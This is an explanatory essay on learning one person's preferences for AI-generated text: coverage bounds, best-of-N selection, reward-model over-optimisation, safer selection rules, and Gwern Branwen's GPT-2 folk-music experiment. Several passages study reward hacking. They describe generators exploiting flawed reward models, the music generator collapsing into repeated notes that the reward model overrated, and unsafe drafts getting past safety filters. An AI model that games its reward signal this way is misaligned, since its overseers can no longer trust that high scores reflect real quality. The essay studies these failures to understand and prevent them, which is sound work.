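A program that writes twenty drafts and sends one only has to find a draft the reader would approve. This can be much easier than predicting her answer to all twenty. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives conditions under which a program can learn from her approvals and rejections to find such a draft.

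In this setting, the program receives a subject each morning, and the generator independently writes k drafts on it, called a slate. The reader's taste gives a draft a reward of 1 if she would approve it and 0 otherwise. The program is given only a class of tastes that includes hers, such as all rules that approve every draft above some length. It trains on slates in which she has marked every draft, then picks one draft from a new slate. The class is learnable if, for any permitted failure rate ε, some finite slate size and some finite number of training slates keep the chance of a bad pick below ε. The guarantee also allows a small probability δ that training goes wrong because the training slates are unrepresentative.

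### Coverage

No rule can pick a good draft from a slate that has none. Hanneke and colleagues therefore assume coverage: on almost every subject, each draft has a probability of at least γ of being one the reader would approve. The chance that all k drafts are bad is then at most (1 − γ)^k, which is less than e^(−γk). With natural logarithms, this is no more than ε if

k ≥ (1/γ)·log(1/ε).

If the reader would approve 5% of drafts (γ = 0.05) and we allow a 1% chance of failure, the bound gives 20 × 4.6, or about 92 drafts, slightly above the exact minimum of 90. With only 20 drafts, all of them would be bad 36% of the time. If the reader would approve only 2% of drafts, the bound rises to 230.

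The assumption has to hold for each subject. A generator might average a 5% approval rate because it writes well about housing, but never write anything she likes about gardening, in which case generating more gardening drafts will not help.

### The alignment dimension

When the slate contains a good draft, the program still has to find it. Given d pairs of drafts, with both drafts in a pair on the same subject, there are 2^d ways to choose one draft from each pair. A class of tastes shatters the pairs if, for every such choice, it contains a taste that approves the chosen drafts and rejects the others. The alignment dimension of the class is the largest d for which it shatters some set of d pairs, or infinity if there is no largest d. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

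Suppose the reader approves every draft above an unknown length. No taste in this class approves a draft and rejects a longer one, so the class cannot shatter any pair and its dimension is 0. The program needs no training because it can pick the longest draft in the slate, which she would approve if she would approve any of them.

Suppose she approves lengths within an unknown interval, the same for every subject. The class shatters one pair, because one interval can contain only the shorter draft and another only the longer. It cannot shatter two pairs. That would require an interval that contains the shortest of the four drafts and the longer draft of the other pair, but not the shorter draft of that other pair. No such interval exists, because the excluded draft's length lies between the other two. The dimension is therefore 1, and the class is learnable.

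Finally, suppose there are infinitely many possible articles, and the ones she approves could be any set of them. For any number of separate pairs, and any choice of one article from each pair, some set matches those choices, so the dimension is infinite. Her answers about articles she has seen give no information about the others, so no amount of training will help.

The standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, the VC dimension, counts single items instead of pairs. It is the largest number of items for which the class contains every combination of approvals and rejections. If the reader's minimum length varies from subject to subject without any pattern, the VC dimension is infinite, because she could approve or reject a 1,000-word article on each new subject regardless of her decisions on the others. But the alignment dimension is still 0, and picking the longest draft still works.

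This example also causes trouble for the natural method of learning a yes-or-no label for every possible draft and then picking a draft labelled yes. Suppose the generator writes drafts of only two lengths on a new subject, one just above her minimum and one just below. The program cannot determine the minimum for that subject, so its labels will distinguish the drafts little better than chance. A numerical score that rises with length would solve this case, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a score first works in general.

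A program can also fail by being too cautious, accepting a draft only if the reader would approve it under every taste consistent with her answers so far. In another of the paper's examples, put in terms of articles, each subject has a plain version and an illustrated one. The reader always approves the plain version, except on one unknown subject where she always approves the illustrated one. She may approve or reject the other version. On a new subject, the program cannot rule out that this is the exception, so it rejects both versions. Yet the dimension is only 1, and a program that normally picks the plain version will make a mistake on at most one subject.

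### The tournament

To prove that a finite dimension is enough, Hanneke and colleagues train a comparator, a model that picks whichever of two drafts the reader is more likely to approve. They take one random pair from each training slate and discard it if she gave both drafts the same mark. From the remaining pairs, the comparator learns to pick the draft she approved. The alignment dimension of the class of tastes equals the VC dimension of the comparisons it produces, so they can apply a known learning method.

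On a new slate, the comparator judges every pair of drafts, and a draft gets one point for each win. Suppose the slate has G good drafts and B bad ones, and the comparator is right about every pair that contains one of each. Each good draft beats all B bad ones, so it has at least B points. A bad draft can beat only other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 points. The draft with the most points must therefore be good, however the comparator ranks two good drafts or two bad ones.

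The proof splits the failure rate ε evenly between slates with no good draft and wrong comparisons. For γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this means k = 106 drafts and 5,565 pairs, so the comparator can be wrong on only about one in 1.1 million random pairs. The proof requires on the order of k²/ε training slates, which is also about 1.1 million, multiplied by the dimension and some smaller factors. No reader would mark that many, but this is an upper bound, and Hanneke and colleagues have not determined the minimum.

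The proof that an infinite dimension rules out learning uses so many shattered pairs that a new slate will probably contain only drafts from pairs the program has never seen. Any draft the program picks then has an even chance of being approved.

The theorem requires that the reader's answers contain no errors and that her real taste belong to the assumed class. She must also mark whole slates, although the tournament method uses only two marks from each. A program that sends her one article a day gets only one mark per subject. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which classes are learnable from such single-response data, but conjecture that the same dimension determines this.

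### Best-of-N selection

Once answers contain errors, no simulator can identify the good drafts with certainty. The usual approach is still to generate N drafts and send the one that the reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-N selection. It is easy to add to an existing generator because the generator needs no retraining. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has used it with two candidates in a live product. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so doubling every score does not change which draft is sent.

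Selection changes what the reader receives, as if a different generator had written it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of this change. For each draft, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes it, then average over the drafts served. To calculate it, let u be the share of the generator's possible drafts that score below a given draft. For a random draft, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N drafts lies below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). This density is also the factor by which selection makes the draft more likely, and averaging its logarithm gives

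log N − (N − 1)/N.

At N = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. At N = 1,000, it is only 5.9 nats. The formula assumes that there are no ties and no single draft is very likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a lower bound on how far the formula can overstate the divergence. If a generator has only two possible drafts, each equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

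### Selection error

Suppose the appeal of a random draft and the reward model's error are independent, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. The draft with the highest score probably has both high appeal and a large positive error. Selection error is the gap between that draft's score and its true appeal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for this case. On average, the share of a high score that reflects true appeal is the variance of appeal divided by the sum of the variances of appeal and scoring error. Here that share is one half. The best of 100 drafts scores about 3.5 on average, so its true appeal averages about 1.8.

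| Drafts | Average score of the winner | Its true appeal | True appeal if the scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Generating more drafts still helps, but it makes the winning draft's score more misleading. If the reader's threshold τ is 2, the logistic model turns a score of 3.5 into an 82% chance of approval, while the draft's true appeal of 1.8 gives 45%. A publisher that requires a 60% chance would send this article by mistake. Halving every score would correct the forecast without changing which draft wins, but the program needs the reader's actual answers to some of the articles it has scored to know that one half is the right factor.

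*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selection error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### The over-optimisation curves

In the normal example, true appeal keeps rising with N, but Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can fall. Human judges would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, instead. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then selected responses with the smaller models and scored those responses with the gold model. The results showed over-optimisation, in which the smaller model's score kept rising as N grew, while the gold score rose and then fell.

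Let d be the square root of the divergence. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β·d),

where α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly over-optimisation sets in. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak were at N = 16, for example, the whole gain would disappear at about N = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with N up to 60,000.

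They suggest that ordinary noise in the scores makes the gold score rise more slowly than the predicted one, as in the normal example, and they link this to α. They attribute most of the fall to drafts unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

More training data and larger reward models both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

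When Gao and colleagues used the reward model to retrain the generator by reinforcement learning, the gold score again rose and then fell. Such over-optimisation can affect deployed products, as it seems to have done in April 2025 after OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal to ChatGPT's training. A person's approval may also not match what she really wants, a source of error that Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out because they used a gold model.

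### When more candidates make things worse

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of adding candidates depends on how common very large scoring errors are. The result assumes that true quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it. Suppose a draft gets an extraordinarily high score of 21. It could have quality 0 and an error of 21, or quality 1 and an error of 20. With normal errors, the larger error is far less likely, so the highest-scoring drafts are mostly good and more candidates keep helping. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are relatively common, the two errors are almost equally likely. A very high score is then almost no evidence of quality, and as N grows, the winner's average quality falls back to that of a random draft. With Laplace errors, which lie in between, the winner's average quality levels off.

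The quality of the selected draft can fall further if the scoring errors are larger for bad drafts than for good ones. The most extreme scores then come mainly from bad drafts, and best-of-N can do worse than picking at random, even if the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Rare flaws in the reward model are hard to detect in advance, and a test with 20 drafts cannot show that choosing from 1,000 would be safe. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a certain kind of bad draft that the generator writes once in a thousand times. The program selects such a draft 2% of the time with N = 20 and 63% of the time with N = 1,000.

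Gui and colleagues found few failures with real reward models. They tested 13 models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per question. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response, and all six were on a coding task. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three other models, accuracy fell as soon as N exceeded 1, and by N = 32 it had dropped by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

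They then used half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 responses. An article writer could choose a limit in a similar way, by tracking the reader's approval rate at several values of N, but each value would need many answers from her. Errors in predicting her taste may also differ from errors in tasks with a correct answer.

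### Safer selection rules

With plain best-of-N, one number has two jobs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far it falls short of a better generator used for comparison. Apart from constants and a logarithm, their bound is

C/N + √(N·e²),

where e² is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's ordinary output. C measures coverage, and it is larger when the original generator rarely writes what the better one would. If the better generator writes only drafts that the reader would approve, in the same proportions as the original, then C = 1/γ, or 20 when γ is 0.05. A larger N shrinks the first term because the slate is more likely to contain a good draft. It also increases the second, because the winner is more likely to be a draft that the reward model overrates.

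Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every selection rule falls short by at least a quarter of √(C·e²). With C = 20 and a typical error of 0.1, that is 0.11 units of reward. Extra computation cannot remove this shortfall, so the program would need a better reward model or a better generator to reduce it.

Safer rules limit how strongly selection can favour any one draft. In soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues analyse, the chance of choosing a draft is proportional to e^(λ·score), so a small λ gives nearly random choices and a large one gives ordinary best-of-N. Huang and colleagues' rule, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each draft a weight of (score − c)/b, or zero if that is negative. The constant b sets the degree of caution, and the program calculates the cut-off c so that the average weight is 1. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N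 for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose something simpler, which is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the drafts. For four drafts with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rules give these chances of selection:

| Rule | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 1 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, b = 1 | 0% | 8% | 33% | 58% |
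| Random from the top half, M = 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The difference matters most when there are many drafts. Best-of-N can make a draft up to N times as likely as the generator did, so its exposure to rare errors grows with N. With M = 20, Sriraman and Block's rule picks at random from the top 50 of 1,000 drafts, or the top 500 of 10,000, so selection makes a draft at most about 20 times as likely, however many drafts there are. InferenceTimePessimism has a similar limit, which depends on b. The actual algorithm uses one set of drafts to calculate the cut-off and draws the final choice from a second set. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of their own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, did not fall.

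A program that needs only an approval may not gain much from the more elaborate rules. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen draft is better than a random one from the generator. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any rule can guarantee. This also holds when every draft is simply good or bad. The safer rules mainly protect against setting N too high, and they have their own settings to tune. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the main method where that protection is not needed.

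Khalaf and colleagues choose the setting with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which uses a sample of drafts with both predicted and true rewards to find where true reward peaks. They also propose drawing the number of drafts from a Poisson distribution and adding one. This closely approximates the best possible trade-off between predicted reward and divergence, with only one number to tune.

Their method relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, that true reward under best-of-N has no more turning points than the curve relating a draft's score rank to its average quality. If that curve rises, falls and rises again, true reward may too, and a program that stops at the first peak could miss a better one.

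Adding a filter may not solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that removes candidates with a learned safety model, then picks the highest-scoring one left. The unsafe candidates that get past the filter can be the ones that score highest. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious factual error and the filter catches 95% of those. Only one draft in 200 then has such an error and passes the filter. But if these errors also make an article exciting enough to always get the top score, a program that writes 100 drafts will pick one with an error 39% of the time.

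### How much selection the answers can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend Gao and colleagues' work by relating the safe amount of selection to the amount of training data. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. After M comparisons, no selection rule with a divergence of at most K can gain more than

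s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a new prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the program knows nothing about any others. At best, it can pick the finest of the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold score each reward model reached closely followed the square root of log M. A simple logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but less well for the larger ones. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

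If the gain is strictly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. The result also suggests that N can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, because the divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1. Choosing among many thousands of drafts is therefore risky when a program has only a few hundred answers from one reader. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, so a simulator that generalises well from features such as length and tone might allow choosing among more drafts.

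*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies reward models trained on comparisons between the best of N candidates and a rejected one. A larger N makes the difference between the two clearer, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the best drafts, so the model learns less about those in the middle. The paper recommends a larger N when a person's answers are scarce and a smaller N when generating drafts is the main constraint. Answers from a single reader are usually scarce, which favors a larger N.

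Fresh answers also help with over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a newly trained reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round. The extra rounds would reduce losses from unfamiliar drafts but not from ordinary noise. For the article writer, this means asking the reader about the drafts that selection now favours, because her earlier answers may be of little use in judging them.

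## One listener rating machine-written music

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen tried this kind of repeated retraining with himself as the only judge. As he describes in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, a program composed folk tunes and he chose between them in pairs. A reward model learned from his choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the program to write tunes the reward model scored highly. After about 23 rounds, about 7,400 ratings and more than 40 hours of listening, he liked the new tunes no better than the old ones.

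### How the loop worked

The generator was GPT-2-117M, a small language model from OpenAI. In *GPT-2 Folk Music*, Branwen describes training it on 205,304 different tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. Letters stand for notes, a few lines at the top give the title, metre and key, and other software turns the text into sound.

Early on, the generator kept inserting stray spaces that made some tunes unplayable, and Branwen's hundreds of ratings against such tunes made no difference. His collaborator Shawn Presser suspected that the cause was how GPT-2 divides text into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters designed around English words and the spaces between them. ABC notation doesn't need spaces, so Branwen deleted them all from the training data and retrained the generator, and the errors disappeared. Feedback can only steer a generator towards things it can write, so it's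 better to check for faults like this before asking anyone for ratings.

To rate a pair, Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each tune and picked one or declared a tie. He could rate about 200 pairs in an hour before he needed a break. He tried doing other things at the same time, but even reading made him forget the first tune before he had heard the second. The total of 7,429 ratings is somewhat higher than the number of comparisons he made, because he recorded each tie as two ratings, one for each tune.

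A script also rated tunes automatically. A tune lost if the software could not turn it into sound or if it contained a pattern from Branwen's blacklist. This added about 18,000 ratings, or 71% of the final data. Branwen intended a tie when both tunes were broken, but his published script checks the first tune before it reaches that case and records a win for the second. Because the tunes were in random order, the winner in those cases was random.

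The reward model started as a copy of the music generator and learned to score tunes by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the ratings. The reinforcement-learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), had the generator write batches of tunes and adjusted it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity it tried to maximise was

r(tune) − c·log(π(tune)/ρ(tune)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the adjusted generator writes the tune, ρ is the probability that the original generator writes it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A tune that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 6.9c. The average of the logarithm is the same divergence that measures the effect of best-of-N selection, so the penalty keeps the generator close to what it learned from real music.

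Branwen then rated tunes from the adjusted generator, retrained the reward model and started another round. The first rounds took a few hours of computing and the later ones up to about a day.

For the final test, Branwen compared 210 pairs of tunes, one from the adjusted generator and one from an unadjusted one. He listened to each tune for up to 20 seconds without knowing which was which. The adjusted generator won 93 times, which is 44%, not the 46% he reports. If the two generators were equally good, a result at least this far from half would happen about 11% of the time, so the test does not show that the tunes got worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 51%, which rules out any large improvement. He also used different sampling settings for the two generators, which could have affected the result slightly in either direction.

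### Why the tunes did not improve

Branwen mainly suspects that he had too few ratings. He notes that OpenAI needed up to 60,000 for some of its tasks. However, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the source of his method and code, reports success at continuing text in a particular style "with very little data". OpenAI's released settings for one of these tasks, making fiction more descriptive, use 4,992 ratings. For each rating, a person picked the best of four continuations, which carries at most 2 bits, so the whole set carries at most about 10,000 bits, compared with 7,429 for Branwen's pairs. That difference seems too small to explain why one project worked and the other failed.

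The two samples in each of Branwen's pairs differed much more than those in OpenAI's. He compared unrelated tunes of up to 256 tokens, while OpenAI's raters compared continuations of 16 to 24 tokens that followed the same opening. When two texts share an opening, the rater's choice must depend on the endings, but unrelated tunes can differ in key, rhythm and melody, and one rating gives the reward model very little information about which difference mattered. Branwen compares shared openings to using identical twins in experiments, and thinks they can reduce the number of ratings needed by orders of magnitude. He used random pairs because they were easier to program.

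The automatic ratings may have made this worse. Branwen worries that the reward model learned mostly to recognise broken notation, since that was what most of its data showed, and learned little about which working tunes he liked.

Two checks would have helped settle the matter. One is to hold back several hundred of Branwen's ratings and see whether the reward model predicts them better as its training data grows. If its accuracy is still rising at 7,000 ratings, more would probably help. The other is to repeat some pairs to measure how often Branwen agrees with himself, since his consistency limits how well any reward model can predict his ratings. The script never showed the same pair twice in a session, so there is no estimate of this.

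His second explanation is that he chose poor settings. He relied on experience and intuition, although the reward model usually took less than an hour to train and he could have tried a few hundred combinations in the three months. He still doesn't know whether the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was too high or too low. He also had only two consumer graphics cards, compared with OpenAI's eight larger ones, so he had to cut each PPO batch from 512 tunes to 18, which makes each adjustment noisier.

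Branwen did test the penalty on divergence. OpenAI's code adjusts c to keep the divergence near a target of 6 nats, and he raised the target to 25 because the penalty seemed to stop the generator from trying anything new. In best-of-N selection, 6 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,100 tunes, and 25 nats to choosing the best of about 200 billion. The comparison is rough because reinforcement learning changes a generator differently, and a larger total is reasonable for texts ten times as long. Still, a target of 25 nats allowed a lot of optimization against a weak reward model. When Branwen went back to a stronger penalty, the generator behaved normally for longer and then failed suddenly, so the higher target was not the only problem.

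Another setting did stop training until Branwen found it. OpenAI's code gives a fixed reward of −1 to any text without a full stop in a certain position, because excerpts that end with a full stop are easier for people to judge. Most tunes in ABC notation contain no full stops, and every tune got −1 regardless of the reward model's score, so PPO had no basis for preferring one tune to another. Branwen had not noticed the rule while working on poems, which do contain full stops. He removed it, so it can't explain the final result.

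The third explanation, that odd samples easily fooled the reward model, has the most direct evidence. In round after round, the generator ended up repeating a single note or short phrase, because the reward model gave such tunes high scores. This is an extreme form of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Branwen added more than a hundred repetitive patterns to his blacklist, but the generator then produced others. The reward model seemed to learn to penalise particular repetitions, but not repetition in general.

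Fresh ratings should in theory correct such mistakes, but each run usually collapsed into variations on a single bad tune. Branwen could give those low ratings, wait another day or two and get one new failure. The failures became more complicated, and later runs lasted longer before they collapsed, so the reward model was probably improving very slowly.

These explanations overlap, since a reward model trained on too few informative pairs will be easy to exploit. Most likely, the reward model learned too little from unrelated pairs, and PPO then exploited its mistakes. Bad settings could have contributed to both problems, and Branwen's experiment can't rule that out.

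He guessed that music might need one to ten million ratings, and even a million would take one person more than 8,000 hours at two a minute. He considered asking the public, who could supply that many, but the reward model would then learn the public's taste instead of his.

### Editing the tune directly

Branwen also concluded that PPO was the wrong tool. PPO treats the reward model as a black box, trying many tunes and using only their scores. But the reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change to any part of a tune would affect its score. Branwen proposes using these calculations to edit tunes directly.

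The program first represents a tune as a list of numbers, z. It then repeats the step

z ← z + s·∂r/∂z,

where r is the score and s is a small step size. The derivative ∂r/∂z gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. The program stops when the tune scores better than the average of the previous collection, or after a fixed number of steps, and turns the numbers back into notes. The listener compares some of the new tunes, and the reward model learns from the answers. If editing every tune this way is too slow, an ordinary generator can learn to imitate the improved ones.

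This method might well find the reward model's mistakes faster, though it would not make the model harder to exploit. Branwen sees the faster discovery as an advantage. A program that edits eleven different tunes at once may expose several weaknesses, while each of his PPO runs exposed about one, so the listener would have more useful failures to give low ratings.

A more serious difficulty is that notes are discrete. Suppose one note corresponds to 0, another to 1, and the score is highest at 0.6. No note corresponds to 0.6, and rounding to 1 may give a worse tune than the program started with. Branwen considers this one of the most likely drawbacks. He points to a 2023 experiment with a small language model that seems to have overcome it, but he does not report trying the method on music.

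He later suggested a simpler approach, training a language model on lists of options ranked from the person's most to least preferred. When the model writes a new list, the first item should be the kind of text that person likes best. He warned against keeping only the winner of each comparison as an example of good writing, because the better of two texts may still be terrible.

### Fewer questions about simpler tastes

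Later methods for single users need far fewer answers, partly because they ask for much less. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, leave the language model unchanged and train only a small reward model, which reads the numerical summary that an existing network makes of a text. While the language model is writing, T-POP considers the 40 most likely next tokens and gives each one a score of

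P(token) + ω·r(text so far + token),

where P is the language model's own probability, r is the small model's estimate of what the user likes, and ω is the weight on that estimate.

In each round, T-POP writes two answers to the same prompt. It writes one by always choosing the token with the highest score, and the other by adding a bonus for tokens that would help it learn more about the user's taste. The user picks an answer, and T-POP retrains the reward model on all the choices so far. This avoids two of Branwen's problems, because both answers respond to the same prompt and the system learns from every choice without retraining a generator.

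GPT-4o, a larger language model, made the choices in place of real users, with instructions to prefer answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Qu and colleagues ran 100 rounds, and in the two tests where they plotted progress, the results improved sharply over the first 20, peaked between 40 and 60, and then stayed level or fell slightly. In one test of the preference for concise answers, a separate reward model scored the unsteered language model at 0.39. T-POP reached 0.56 after 5 choices, 0.63 after 10 and 0.66 by the end.

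AMULET, an earlier method that works from a written description of what the user wants, scored 0.67 in the same test. Across all the tests, T-POP outperformed AMULET by an average of 14.7%, but almost all of that gain came from two of the three language models. If a person can state her preference in one word, asking her for that word may work as well as learning it from dozens of choices. Learning from choices is more useful for preferences she can't put into words, and the main tests didn't include any of those.

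The tests with wrong answers also make it unclear how much T-POP learned from its users. When Qu and colleagues reversed 30% of the choices at random, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, and when they reversed half, it was still 0.610. Choices reversed at random half the time contain no information about what the user prefers, so something other than the user's taste must have produced part of the improvement. Even an untrained reward model scored 0.451, well above the unsteered language model.

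Too much steering also hurt results here, which were best with ω at 1 and fell when it rose to 2 or 5. The choice of questions also mattered. After 20 rounds, T-POP scored 0.64 with its own bonus, compared with 0.53 when the bonus went to tokens the language model was uncertain about, and 0.51 when the second answer was random.

An older method reduces the problem further by naming the possible preferences in advance. In *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) assume that existing models can score a chatbot's reply for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, so the system only has to learn how much weight a user puts on each. The weights add up to 1, so only two of them need to be learned.

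The system first treats every combination of weights as equally likely. It shows the user the pair of replies that comes closest to splitting the plausible combinations in half. After the user answers, it multiplies the probability of every combination that predicted the answer by 0.7 and of every other combination by 0.3, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A combination that predicted three answers out of four has 43% of the probability of one that predicted all four, so one careless answer does not eliminate the right weights.

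Oh and colleagues tested this on simulated users with fixed weights, some of whom made mistakes. They also tried a second task with three measures of summary quality. The table gives the share of choices the system predicted wrongly after 10, 20 and 100 answers, both when it chose the pairs and when they were random.

| Simulated user | Chosen, 10 | Chosen, 20 | Chosen, 100 | Random, 10 | Random, 20 | Random, 100 |
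|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no mistakes | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Chatbot, about 10% mistakes | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Summaries, no mistakes | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Summaries, about 20% mistakes | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 21.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% |

Ten or twenty answers were enough because somebody had already decided what could matter to a user and built a model to measure it. If a user cares about anything else, more questions won't reveal it. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences change with the situation, while their simulated users kept the same weights throughout. Branwen couldn't have used their method because he had no existing scores for what makes a folk tune good.

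### Emulating one person

In 2026, Branwen's *Guardian Angels* proposed a language model that learns to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences, so that it can write, screen messages and supervise other AI systems for that person. This is much more ambitious than a reward model for tunes. Branwen has founded a company to pursue the idea, so he has a financial interest in it.

The model would start by training on everything the person has written. It would keep training while in use, so that each correction changed it permanently instead of being lost at the end of a conversation. Branwen suggests choosing what to ask her with an ensemble, a group of separately trained versions of the model. The system can go ahead if the versions agree about what she would want. Otherwise, it asks her and trains them all on her answer. He expects many questions at first and eventually only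 a few hard ones a day.

An ensemble can miss mistakes that all its members share. Several reward models trained on Branwen's music ratings might all have given high scores to repeated notes, and the system would then have had no reason to ask him about them. A person's writing is also an imperfect guide to what she would approve, since she may enjoy articles she would never write.

The plan is practical only if a person's preferences can be learned from few enough answers, and Branwen conjectures that they can. He writes that, given a good enough encoding, major differences between people, such as personality and moral values, seem to require "perhaps kilobits of information". He offers no measurement to support this figure.

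A kilobit is 1,000 bits, so collecting one would take at least 1,000 yes-or-no answers, or about 1,900 from someone who makes a mistake one time in ten. At Branwen's speed of rating tunes, that would take between five and ten hours. But the estimate depends heavily on the encoding. With a directory that fully described everyone alive, 33 bits would be enough to pick out one person, because the directory would contain everything else about her.

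In Branwen's own experiment, the reward model did not learn his taste in folk tunes from 7,429 ratings, which could have carried up to 7.4 kilobits. Collecting several kilobits of answers is therefore not enough by itself. The result doesn't refute the conjecture, because he compared random pairs instead of carefully chosen ones, and a small language model from 2019 was probably a poor encoding of musical taste.

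For a prototype, he wants to train a language model on about a gigabyte of his own writing and measure how well it predicts recent comments left out of the training data. He would also score each member of the ensemble on how well it predicted his answers to new questions, and periodically replace the worst. Researchers could extend this plan to test the conjecture by training other copies of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and more well-chosen answers, then comparing their predictions with those of the model trained on all the writing. The conjecture would look plausible if a few thousand answers did nearly as well, and wrong if the predictions were still improving steadily after 100,000, although its defenders could still blame the encoding.

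The test would need people other than Branwen, because large language models have trained on millions of his words. A model that seemed to learn his preferences from a few thousand answers might have already picked up many of them from his writing.

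## Borrowing from other users when one person gives few answers

Branwen's reward model was trained on 7,429 ratings from a single listener, which were too few. A program with many readers can use what it has learned about earlier readers as a starting point for each new one. If earlier readers who disliked sarcasm also tended to dislike exclamation marks, a new reader's rejection of one sarcastic article is evidence that they dislike both.

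The usual way to do this is reward factorisation, which writes the appeal of item x to user u as a weighted sum of K shared components:

r_u(x) = Σ λ_k φ_k(x) = λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … + λ_Kφ_K(x).

As in Oh and colleagues' method, each component φ_k scores one aspect of taste, such as brevity, and only the weights λ differ between people. The program learns the components from all its readers' answers, so it needs a new reader's answers only to find her weights.

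With 10 components, the program has to learn 10 weights and a threshold for her. By the earlier estimates, keeping the typical error in an article's appeal at 0.45 takes about 20 answers per weight when she approves half of what she sees. That comes to about 200 answers for 10 components, compared with 2,000 for 100 separate features. The estimate of 200 assumes that the program already knows the components exactly and that they describe her taste completely.

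Other readers' answers also provide a better starting guess for her weights. Suppose people's weights on a component typically differ from the average by 0.3. Starting from the average is then as informative as about 44 of her own answers (1/(0.3² × 0.25)). Even ten answers can be useful for correcting a good guess.

### Filling in a table of answers

The readers' preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each reader and a column for each article. Each cell contains the gap between the article's appeal to that reader and the reader's threshold, but the program has a yes or a no for only a few cells. If 10 components and a threshold produce all the gaps, the table has a rank of at most 11. For 1,000 readers and 1,000 articles, this means about 11 × 2,000 = 22,000 numbers determine all million cells.

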